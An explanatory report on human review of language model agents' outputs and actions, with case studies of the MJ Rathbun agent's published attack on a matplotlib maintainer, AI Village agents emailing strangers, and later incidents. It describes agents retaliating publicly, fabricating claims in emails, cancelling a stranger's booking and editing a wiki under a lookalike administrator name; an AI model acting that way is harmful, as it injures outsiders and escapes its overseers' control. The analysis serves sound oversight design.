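# Publishing and acting without human review: language model agents, why the checks were dropped and what followed

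## What counts as review, and what it means to publish without it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. With an ordinary chatbot, a person reads the reply and decides what to do with it. An agent is a language model with tools that let it also post, send, buy, delete or run code. The person or organisation that sets an agent running, and decides what it may do without being asked, is its operator. A gate is any check, by a person or a program, that can stop an output or an action before it takes effect.

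Most agents seem to work under some kind of safeguard. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its customers' agents. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example. The figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and nearly half of them were software work.

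### From instruction to public effect

An agent that answers questions on a company's social media account, for example, starts from an instruction with two parts. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model in advance, and the other is a question that a member of the public has just posted. The operator's software sends both to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model's output may include a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool ("post reply") and fills in its inputs (the text of the reply).

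At this point the model's request has had no effect. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own"; the operator's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, carries out the request and returns the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence for OpenAI's models, with the code running "on the application side". Release comes last, when that code sends the text to the social network and strangers can read it.

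The natural place for a check is between the tool call and its execution, where ordinary code can hold the call, show it to a person, pass it to another program or refuse it. The operator can also leave a tool off the list or withhold an account password before the run, and a person can approve the agent's plan before it makes any calls. Another option is to have the tool write to a queue of drafts, so that executing the call does not yet publish anything. After release, people can only correct or delete what was published.

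What a reviewer can catch depends on when the review happens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later call, and that a request for approval after an irreversible action only notifies the reviewer and gives them no control over it.

An instruction in the system prompt, such as "Never discuss a customer's account in public", makes a bad reply less likely but can't block one if the model produces it anyway. For this reason, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends system-level controls, especially for riskier actions. For example, taking a tool away is safer than telling the model not to use it.

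### Kinds of gate

The same model can run under close supervision or none. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting in the surrounding software that an operator can adjust for each task and tool.

The strictest form of review is prior review, where a person looks at every output before release. It is also the most expensive, and it delays each item until someone has read it.

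Operators can avoid most of that burden by asking for confirmation of risky actions only. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that low-risk reads go ahead with a log entry, that medium-risk operations pass an automated check on the server, and that external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments need fresh approval from the owner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar scheme in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asked for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

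Requiring confirmation only for risky actions works well for an agent that mostly reads files and occasionally sends something, but less well for one whose whole job is to publish. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, along with permanent deletion and payments. By that standard, every reply from the social media agent is risky, and a person would have to review each one before it is posted. To review fewer replies, the operator has to choose which ones need approval based on their content.

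Sorting by content requires some signal of which outputs are doubtful. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much such a signal reduces review, using six kinds of financial document work and models from four families. With a plain tool that stated no confidence, the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything, so 100% of the output needed review. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 set-ups. The result may not carry over to published prose, because stated confidence was almost useless for telling right claims from wrong ones in summaries of real company filings.

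An automated check replaces the human reader with a program. The program may be a fixed rule (no links, no more than ten posts an hour), a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, or a second language model. IMDA prefers fixed rules for higher-risk actions and model-based checks for harms that are hard to define in advance. Having a model check its own work seems to be the weakest kind of automated check. Ahuja added a second pass in which the tool checked its output against the source. This took about 2.3 times as long as the plain tool, but the share needing human review fell only from 49% to 44%, the tolerance held in 16 of 20 set-ups, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

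Sampling means that a person reads some of the outputs, picked at random or by rule. If the sample is drawn before release, the reviewer can stop only the items in it. The main use of sampling is to estimate how often the agent goes wrong. After-the-fact review, in full or by sample, happens once the outputs have had their effect, so it cannot block them. Its value depends on whether somebody can undo the damage. IMDA compares an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

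Limits on what an agent can access do not require judging its output. An agent without the password to the company's account cannot post there, whatever it writes.

Operators usually combine these. Dayos, a business software company whose case IMDA describes, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic:

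| Share of requests | Examples | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | No engineer involved; the user who asked confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections, corrections to account mappings | The agent diagnoses and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Off limits to the agent |

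The sample audit is defensible here because every action in the top row can be reversed. A company that used the same arrangement for public posts would reduce its review work, but without the reversibility that makes the arrangement safe.

### Three ways of having no review

Sometimes a system never had a review step. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. But this is a "SHOULD", which in technical standards means a recommendation, and the protocol doesn't require any particular form of user interaction. The duties of the server that provides the tools, such as validating inputs and limiting the rate of calls, are a "MUST". A developer can therefore follow every binding rule and ship a product with no confirmation step. Defaults have a similar effect. IMDA describes the default settings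 of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, as permissive, so someone who installs it and changes nothing gets little review without having decided against it.

In other cases a review step existed and somebody removed it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they had moved from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring is reasonable for code on one's own machine, but it is a poor substitute for approval of emails and public posts, because the user has to interrupt before the message goes out.

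In the remaining case, nominal review, a check formally exists but people approve items without really scrutinizing them. One cause is approval fatigue, in which a person scrutinizes items less after approving many that were mostly harmless. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds time pressure as another.

European law now distinguishes real review from nominal review. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Organisations can therefore still publish such text without review if they label it. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) define human review as deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, with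 fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking, cursory approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy do not qualify. Automated review does not qualify either, although it may prevent a great deal of harm. The penalty for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

Nominal review is hard to spot from outside because the records contain an approval either way. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change something and how long they take. But a low rejection rate may mean either that the reviewer has stopped reading or that the agent rarely errs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a more direct measure, the share of known machine errors that reviewers accept. To calculate it, an operator needs a set of outputs whose errors someone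 has already identified.

### Reviewing outputs and reviewing changes

All of the gates above apply to single outputs or actions. An operator can also review changes to the system that produces them, such as a new model, a new tool or an edited system prompt. The two kinds of review catch different things. A person who reads each reply may notice a false claim but miss that a prompt edit has made the whole account more aggressive. The person who approves that edit won't notice the false claim, because they don't see the replies.

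PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, uses a system that drafts sections of internal reports. Subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. A separate technical team designs the prompts, watches for changes in the model and manages updates through the firm's usual change procedure.

IMDA suggests matching the depth of change review to the risk, with a lighter process for minor changes such as prompt refinements and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. Treating prompt refinements as minor is questionable when nobody reads the outputs. One sentence in a system prompt can affect every later post, and the review of that sentence may be the only human check.

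Testing a change once or twice is weak evidence that it is safe. In Ahuja's study, 57 of 72 set-ups got everything right in a single demonstration, but only 32 met a stricter standard that also covered accuracy across repeated runs, consistency, genuine citations and informative confidence.

If an AI system rewrites a text after a person has approved it, the approval doesn't cover the new version. Under the Commission's guidelines, any substantive AI change after sign-off cancels the exemption from labelling.

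### When a gate pays

Whether a gate is worth having depends on the losses it prevents and the burden it adds. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the gate stops (its catch rate), and *L* the average loss from a harmful output that gets through. The gate then prevents an average loss of *p·d·L* per output.

Against this stands *c*, the cost of checking one item. There is also the cost of stopping harmless items by mistake. If *f* is the false-stop rate, the share of harmless outputs that the gate wrongly stops, and *v* is the value lost each time, that adds (1 − *p*)·*f·v*. The gate pays when

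*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·v*

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of outputs are harmful and each harmful one costs $200, an average of $1 per output. If a check costs $0.50 and review wrongly stops 2% of harmless outputs at a loss of $5 each, review costs about $0.60 per output. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful outputs saves $0.80 per output, which is more than review costs. A reviewer who barely reads and catches 15% saves only $0.15, so the operator would do better without review. Review breaks even at a catch rate of about 60%.

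Two variations on the same invented figures, per 1,000 outputs, show why cheap or partial checks can still be worthwhile:

| Gate | Loss avoided | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output, $0.50 each, catches 80% | $800 | $600 | +$200 |
| Every output, $0.50 each, catches 15% | $150 | $600 | −$450 |
| Every output, $0.01 each, catches 15% | $150 | $110 | +$40 |
| Riskiest tenth only, $0.50 each, catches 80% | $720 | $60 | +$660 |

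The last row assumes that the operator can pick out the tenth of outputs that contains 90% of the harmful ones. Checking only that tenth is then much better than checking everything, but the advantage disappears if the operator can't sort the outputs well.

An earlier version of the rule comes from factory inspection. The statistician W. Edwards Deming held that, under certain conditions, a manufacturer should inspect every incoming part if the share of defects exceeds the cost of inspection divided by the cost of a failure, and otherwise inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells his example of a television maker that paid $0.30 to test each circuit, when a bad one cost $30 to fix. Testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. The actual rate was 0.015%, but the company was testing every circuit. Deming's version assumes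 a perfect inspector, while Lonkar's allows for errors that remain after review but has no separate term for false stops.

In practice, *p* is hard to know. With the 80% reviewer, the invented gate is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.37% of outputs are harmful. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is below that level, an operator would need to check roughly 800 consecutive outputs thoroughly and find no harmful ones. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of clean outputs needed is about three divided by the error rate. An operator who drops all checking also stops learning whether *p* has risen, which is why even Deming's "no inspection" included occasional inspection.

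The catch rate also varies with how hard the reviewer looks. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings, and sometimes told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were. It then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The experiment involved no people, but it shows how a reputation for reliability can weaken the review meant to test it.

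The rule also relies on average loss, which is a poor guide to irreversible harm. A gate may fail the test on ordinary days and still be the only safeguard against a ruinous message. To address this, Lonkar sets a maximum tolerable rate for each critical kind of error, and good results elsewhere cannot offset exceeding it.

Whether the gate is worth its cost also depends on who bears the loss. If the operator bears only $40 of the $200 loss and outsiders bear the rest, the 80% gate saves the operator $0.16 per output at a cost of $0.60. Dropping it is then profitable for the operator but a net loss for everyone taken together. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers can shift more of the loss onto the operator, but only if the harm is traced to the operator.

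The calculation also omits delay. Its term for false stops covers harmless outputs that are never published, but prior review also delays the outputs it lets through. In the invented example, a delay that costs more than $0.20 per output cancels the gain from the 80% gate. A news alert can easily lose that much value in an hour, while a quarterly report probably loses nothing.

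## The agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a hostile blog post about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its code. The agent's operator, who later came forward anonymously, says they did not read the post before it went online.

### From a closed request to a published attack

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and a maintainer accepts or closes each one. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes a surge of low-quality pull requests produced with AI. To save the maintainers' time, the project required any new code to involve a person who could show that they understood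 the change.

The agent's request replaced one array function with faster equivalents. According to its blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it first replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files without testing the result. Matplotlib's automated tests failed almost immediately, and the agent cut the change back to nine replacements in four files.

Shambaugh saw from the account's website that he was dealing with an agent, and he closed the request. Besides the general rule, the maintainers had reserved this task for human newcomers. Shambaugh had found the speed-up himself and spent longer writing up the task than he would have spent coding it, so that a beginner could make a first contribution. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running the code, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone.

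The agent logged what it did next in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It searched Shambaugh's past contributions with GitHub's command-line tool and found that the project had accepted similar work from him. It then wrote a post contrasting his 25% speed-up with its own 36%, a saving of about seven millionths of a second. It published the post on its own website and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The first link was wrong, so the agent deleted that comment and posted a corrected one. The lessons it listed included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

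The post ran to about 1,100 words and had Shambaugh's name in the title. It blamed his decision on prejudice, insecurity and fear of being replaced. Shambaugh says it presented hallucinated details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. At first he called it defamatory. A month later, in an interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), he said he didn't consider it libelous, because the untrue parts were not materially damaging.

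The agent's post persuaded some readers. By Shambaugh's own rough estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion.

The agent soon published an apology, which the blogger DeepakNess quotes, and promised to read project policies before contributing. But the attack stayed online. The agent kept submitting code to other projects, and the operator left it running for six days after the attack. Its GitHub account became inactive around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

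### How the operator removed review

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that runs on the user's own computer and connects a language model to messaging apps and other tools. Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot in November 2025. According to the timeline in *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, it took the name OpenClaw on 29 January 2026, less than two weeks before the attack.

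An ordinary chatbot waits for a message, but OpenClaw prompts itself. The agent reads a checklist from a file every 30 minutes by default and decides whether anything needs doing, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. Rathbun's operator had it create more scheduled reminders to check for mentions on GitHub, find projects, open requests and respond to comments, so it could reply to a maintainer's comment without anyone prompting it.

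The operator gave the agent its own accounts and an isolated virtual machine. This kept the operator's personal data out of its reach but did not protect anyone else. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This made it harder for any of them to notice a pattern of bad behaviour.

The operator had a chance to review the agent's replies but in effect approved them in advance. The agent sometimes told the operator about a new comment or mention, and in the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes the usual answer as "you respond, dont ask me". Other messages were about as short, such as "respond how you want".

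The statement suggests two reasons for the lack of close supervision. The operator thought of the project as "a kind of social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and close supervision would have changed the experiment. The operator also found it more convenient to read a blog than to get messages, so they told the agent to blog often about its work. As a result, the operator regularly saw the agent's work only on a public website, where everyone else could read each post at the same time.

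After the attack, the agent passed on some of the negative reactions to the operator, who says they replied only, "you should act more professional". The operator's statement does not explain why they left the agent running for six more days. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too curious about the experiment to end it.

The agent's character came from a file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw gives the model in normal sessions. It works like part of a system prompt, except that the agent can edit it. The table compares Rathbun's file with OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* as it appeared online in July 2026. The template may have been worded differently in February.

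| Subject | Default template | Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone" | "Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Disagreement | Have opinions | Have strong opinions; "Don't stand down"; push back when necessary |
| Asking for help | Be resourceful before asking | Always work it out first, then ask if stuck |
| Public actions | Be careful with anything public; when in doubt, ask first | No equivalent |
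| Limits | Keep private things private; send no half-baked replies | "Don't be an asshole"; leak nothing private; everything else is allowed |

The operator does not know when "Don't stand down" and another line about championing free speech entered the file. Both versions of the file invite the agent to change it as it learns, and require only that it tell the user when it does. The agent may therefore have rewritten its own standing instructions and acted on them without anyone reviewing the change or the result.

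### The dispute over autonomy

Before the operator came forward, 404 Media cautioned in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that nobody could know whether Rathbun was an agent acting autonomously or a person pretending to be one. After reading the operator's statement, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat.

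The best evidence that the agent acted autonomously is the activity record. Shambaugh used GitHub data to show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. The agent produced its research and long posts too fast for a person working by hand, and they contained obvious factual errors. The writing also looked machine-made, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a distinct voice. The agent's posts used straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement used curly ones, as if the operator had pasted it from a word processor.

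The record is strong evidence against the 5% case, since one person would not type for 59 hours. It is weaker evidence against the 20% case, because an operator needs only a few seconds to send an instruction. Shambaugh acknowledged to Weiss that somebody could have steered the agent part of the time, but he still thought the operator's hands-off account was more likely than not.

There are other signs that the agent acted on its own. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone had been directing it to cause trouble. The attack also stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was managing the site. The agent said in a GitHub comment that its operator gave it corrective guidance only after the incident, but Shambaugh gave the comment little weight because the agent claimed in the same discussion to have deployed itself.

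The case that the operator directed the attack rests mostly on things nobody can check. The operator is anonymous, has an obvious interest in playing down their role, and released no logs of their messages to the agent. They could have invented the SOUL.md file or sent instructions at any point in the 59 hours, and they waited six days to come forward. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun within an hour or two of the story spreading, which suggests a possible profit motive, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were more likely responsible. The operator's statement also contains the words "I did tell it what to say", apparently a slip for "did not", since the lines around it are denials.

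The main evidence that the attack came from a human posing as an agent is that no agent was known to have done this before, and that humans often posed as agents. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study that attributed an estimated 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to humans posing as bots.

Shambaugh also splits his 75% between two possibilities. Either the operator wrote a combative file and then neglected the agent, or the agent's own edits made the file combative. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between, since some lines have clumsy spelling that suggests a human author and others read like machine text.

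He considers it secondary whether the operator ordered the attack, because people can now produce targeted harassment with little effort either way. That is right for the victim, but the answer matters much more when choosing a check on what agents publish, since an operator who ordered the attack would also have approved it.

### The Ars Technica retraction

On 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica ran a story about the affair containing quotations, attributed to Shambaugh's blog, that he had never written. Ars withdrew the story, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised in a note two days after publication. 404 Media dates the withdrawal to the day of publication, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* places it on the day of Fisher's note.

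Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took responsibility. His explanation appears in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (Harrison Dupré). He said he was working in bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotations from a source. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why and got paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI programs, and he guesses that the chatbot could not open the page and made up plausible sentences. By the end of the month, Edwards no longer worked at Ars.

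People wrote and published this article, not an agent acting alone. Ars had a written rule against publishing AI-generated material without a label, but the reporter could not apply it to text they did not realise was AI-generated. Searching the source for each quoted sentence would have caught the problem. This takes seconds and needs no judgement about the article. An editor reading for sense could easily have missed the invented sentences, because they were the kind of thing Shambaugh might have said.

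The correction after publication was also much better than in Rathbun's case. Ars withdrew its story within two days at most, apologised to Shambaugh and faced more than 1,300 reader comments. Shambaugh treats this as accountability working properly, because a publication with a reputation to lose made a mistake and everyone knew whom to blame. Rathbun's operator had no such reputation at stake. Shambaugh told Weiss that identifying the operator would probably require a subpoena to GitHub for an email address and then another to the email provider. Nearly all the harm from the attack therefore fell on Shambaugh, and the operator had little financial reason to pay for a check before publication.

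### Which gate would have stopped the post

The only protection in Rathbun's SOUL.md against this kind of harm was the rule "Don't be an asshole". It left the model to judge what counted as offensive, and nothing outside the model checked that judgement. The file also contained instructions to push back and call things out, so a model could treat a public accusation of prejudice as a defence of principle that the rule allowed.

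A program could instead have held any blog post that named a person. Rathbun published by sending files to its website with an ordinary command, so the program could have searched each new file for personal names and GitHub usernames and put any match in a queue of drafts. It would have held the attack, which had Shambaugh's full name in its title and his username near the top. The previous day's post, about array functions and failed tests, named nobody and would have been published without review. The operator would have had to read only the attack, which was about 1,100 words long and would have taken roughly five minutes.

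Such a filter would also stop harmless posts, such as one thanking a maintainer by name. It would be nearly useless for comments on GitHub, where people address each other by username all the time, and it would miss an attack on "the maintainer who closed my request". An agent that controls its whole computer might also edit or bypass a filter installed there, so the operator would need to keep the website's password on a separate system that releases only approved posts.

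The effect of a review queue also depends on what happens to drafts that nobody reviews. Rathbun's operator gave replies of five to ten words and rarely looked closely. If drafts go out automatically after a few hours, the queue only delays the attack. If they stay unpublished until someone approves them, an operator's inattention keeps posts from going out, including harmful ones. Even then, the operator might have approved the attack without reading it, since someone who answered the uproar with one line about professionalism doesn't seem like a strict reviewer.

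If Shambaugh's odds are right and there is a 25% chance that a person ordered or wrote the attack, a gate under that person's control had at most a 75% chance of stopping it. If the operator of an autonomous agent would have refused the post only half the time, that chance falls to about 38%.

Making the blog private would have been even easier. The operator wanted it to see what the agent was doing, and a private page would have served that purpose equally well, with nothing to review before publication. The agent could still have insulted Shambaugh in a GitHub comment, but matplotlib's maintainers could have hidden the comment or banned the account, whereas they had no such control over the agent's website.

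Matplotlib's own check kept out code that no human had vouched for, but it depended on the maintainers spotting the agent, and Shambaugh told Weiss that he had been lucky that the agent identified itself. A project can also only control what enters it, and the agent reacted to the successful check by attacking the volunteer who had carried it out.

### Changes in the rules, and later cases

OpenClaw appears to have changed its default wording since the July version. The template it had online in November 2026 replaces the advice to ask when in doubt with an instruction to check before "public or outbound actions nobody asked for". The new instruction applies even when the model is sure, but it might not have stopped Rathbun, whose operator had asked for frequent blog posts and told it to respond as it liked.

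Either version is still only text for the model to follow. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using the file for tone, opinions and boundaries, and advises against turning it into "a security policy dump". *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls agents like OpenClaw insecure by default because they combine untrusted inputs, autonomous action and privileged access to a computer. It argues for changing the software's design as well as improving the model's reasoning.

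Software projects have mostly responded by restricting how agents can contribute. By 23 February, matplotlib's policy strictly forbade posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. Golin (2026) copied that wording into a proposal for another project, NuttX. One participant objected that it was too stringent, since people might reasonably use agents to prepare and submit changes that humans had written. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now bars agents from opening issues, submitting requests or commenting, and the project's form for new requests asks contributors to disclose any use of AI. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a related Python project, requires a human to check and submit generated code. These rules make the person who runs the agent responsible for review again, but they work only if that person complies or the maintainers notice a violation.

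*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from online posts, initially recorded the Rathbun case as two incidents and later merged them. One was about the blog post and the other was about a reported second submission under a different persona.

Later cases have involved other kinds of harm to outsiders. In August 2026, according to *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026), an agent removed a stranger from a waiting list. Willison (2026) quotes the agent telling its user that the Australian booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent had "tested" this on the person at the front of the queue, and the cancellation went through, moving its user from fourth place to third. To prevent this, the operator would have needed a confirmation step for any action on somebody else's booking, since a filter for names in blog posts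 would not have stopped it.

Another case was closer to Rathbun's because it involved public writing and a real person's identity. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for working on tasks together. From 26 May they made some edits under a name that looked the same as an administrator's but had one Latin letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one, so an exact search for the administrator's name would have missed them.

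## AI Village: research agents that emailed strangers

AI Village is a public experiment in which language models from several companies pursue open-ended goals together, each with its own computer and email account. Sage, an American nonprofit, runs it and reports on it through a website called AI Digest. Unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, who stayed anonymous, Sage is easy to identify, and it lets anyone replay what its agents did. In late 2025 the agents emailed hundreds of strangers, and nobody at Sage reviewed the messages first.

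### How the Village runs

The project began in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day. By that December there were ten, working about four hours each weekday. According to *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026), by the project's co-creator, each agent takes one action at a time, such as typing text or clicking a point on the screen. Before each action it receives its instructions, its own notes, the latest messages from the other agents and a new screenshot.

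Staff usually set a new goal on Monday and send one to four more messages during the week. They avoid stepping in because they want to see what the agents do unaided. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky, 2026) explains that the project exists because standard benchmarks test narrow skills in controlled settings and don't show what a model does with an internet connection and a goal like "raise money for charity".

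This set-up makes it awkward to check individual tool calls. Most of the agents send email through Gmail's ordinary web page, so Sage's server receives a request to click at certain coordinates, with nothing to mark it as "send email". A program that screened the calls would have to work out from the screenshot that the click would send a message.

### The 300 emails

In November 2025 Sage published its own account of the first large batch, *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025). Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. They were promoting two things they had built, a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and a daily puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false statements. Most also went to addresses that the agents had made up, so only a few dozen reached anyone. (The post at first said that the agents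 had "sent" about 300, and Sage later changed this to "attempted to send".)

Sage found that models made convenient false statements when they had the correct information available. By November, it had not noticed an agent writing down an intention to deceive in its reasoning and then doing so, which would be the clearest evidence of a lie. Tekofsky describes the false statements as "factual errors, hallucinations, or possibly lies", without deciding between these or giving a count of each.

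The best-documented example concerns Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity that turned down the benefits tool in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool by looking at it. The others repeated this claim and exaggerated it in successive emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1's notes contained both its own accurate record of the rejection and Sonnet's claim, without reconciling them. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes a later version in which the tool had cut Heifer's manual screening time by 90%.

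Comparing any of the later charity emails with Heifer's actual replies would have exposed the claim at once, but some light checks would have missed it. Sage later reviewed 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning and found only 64 cases of an agent saying it would fabricate something and then doing so. An automated check for such statements would probably have let the Heifer emails through, since Tekofsky found no declared intent behind them. Reading the first few emails of each campaign wouldn't have been reliable either, because most of the agents in the puzzle-game campaign started out accurate and began inventing users and testimonials after five to ten emails.

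Truthfulness also depended on the model, although the numbers are small. GPT-5 sent seven emails with the same kinds of fabrication, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones.

The made-up addresses accidentally protected most of the intended recipients, but a more capable agent would find real ones. Sage had not yet told the agents to stop emailing strangers.

### The Christmas emails

On 22 December Sage gave ten agents the goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week. An act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the person appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the opening message, which set these terms.

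The agents mostly counted the emails they sent. They set up a procedure to confirm that each message had gone out, which included looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checking that the Sent folder count had risen by one. AI Digest's summary of the week, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and possibly inaccurate in places, gives a running total of 157 acts on Christmas Day. It mentions only one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada, so nearly all of the emails were worth nothing by the standard in the opening message.

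One of the recipients was Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language and of UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed what happened from the transcripts that the Village's website loads in the background. Claude Opus 4.5 had already written to the creators of C# and Python that morning. Its entries on Pike cover six minutes:

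| Time (UTC) | Logged step |
|---|---|
| 18:37 | Found Pike's address in the public record of a code change on GitHub, and typed it into a new email |
| 18:39 | Confirmed the address and typed the subject line |
| 18:42 | Typed the text, six paragraphs on Pike's career |
| 18:43 | Clicked Send and checked that the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 |

The agent's working session ended three times with the email unfinished or unsent. Any of these breaks would have been a natural point to hold the draft for a person to review, and by the third the draft had a recipient, a subject and its full text.

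Pike posted the email on Bluesky and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He objected to the money and equipment that go into AI, and to having "your vile machines thank me for striving for simpler software". Others complained to the agents directly. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, a software developer, told them that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked them to confirm that they had discussed it.

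In the 1980s, Pike himself helped make a program that posted generated text to a Usenet discussion group, where many readers took it for a person, according to Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026).

### Whether the emails were worth sending

Binksmith defended the project in a reply that Willison reproduces. He said Sage wants to know how well agents can do things like run a shop or organise an event. Both require contact with the outside world, so each agent has a Google account. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, Hawking quotes him adding that it is "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents approach open-ended goals.

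Willison objects to letting agents send unsolicited email with no human review. He writes that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that Sage's November post missed the real problem by focusing on those mistakes. He thinks taking up a stranger's time should remain "a uniquely human decision". On that view, even an accurate, well-written thank-you note is wrong if no person decided to send it.

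Binksmith has a point if only time is counted. If 300 people each spent a minute on an email, the total is five hours, and no one lost much. Reviewing the emails before they were sent would have saved little or no time overall, because a member of staff would have needed about as long to read each message as its recipient did. It would have been fairer, though, because the work would have fallen on Sage, which had chosen to run the experiment, rather than on strangers.

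But lost time was a small part of what people minded, and it was not what Pike complained about. Binksmith acknowledged that the reaction was more negative than Sage would have predicted. So Sage had underestimated the average harm from an unwanted email, and therefore the value of having a person review emails before they were sent.

It is harder to say how much Sage would have learned without sending any emails. A queue of unsent drafts would have shown most of the agents' behaviour, because they had chosen whom to write to and what to write before they clicked Send. But the Heifer story started from a real rejection, and the agents would have had no reply to misrepresent if their emails had not been sent. Sage could still have studied that behaviour by approving a few emails and holding the rest.

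### Why Sage chose an instruction

On 26 December, within about a day of the email to Pike, Sage added a line to the agents' prompt telling them not to send unsolicited emails, and posted the same instruction in their group chat. Binksmith said that Sage probably should have done this earlier, when the agents began writing to charities.

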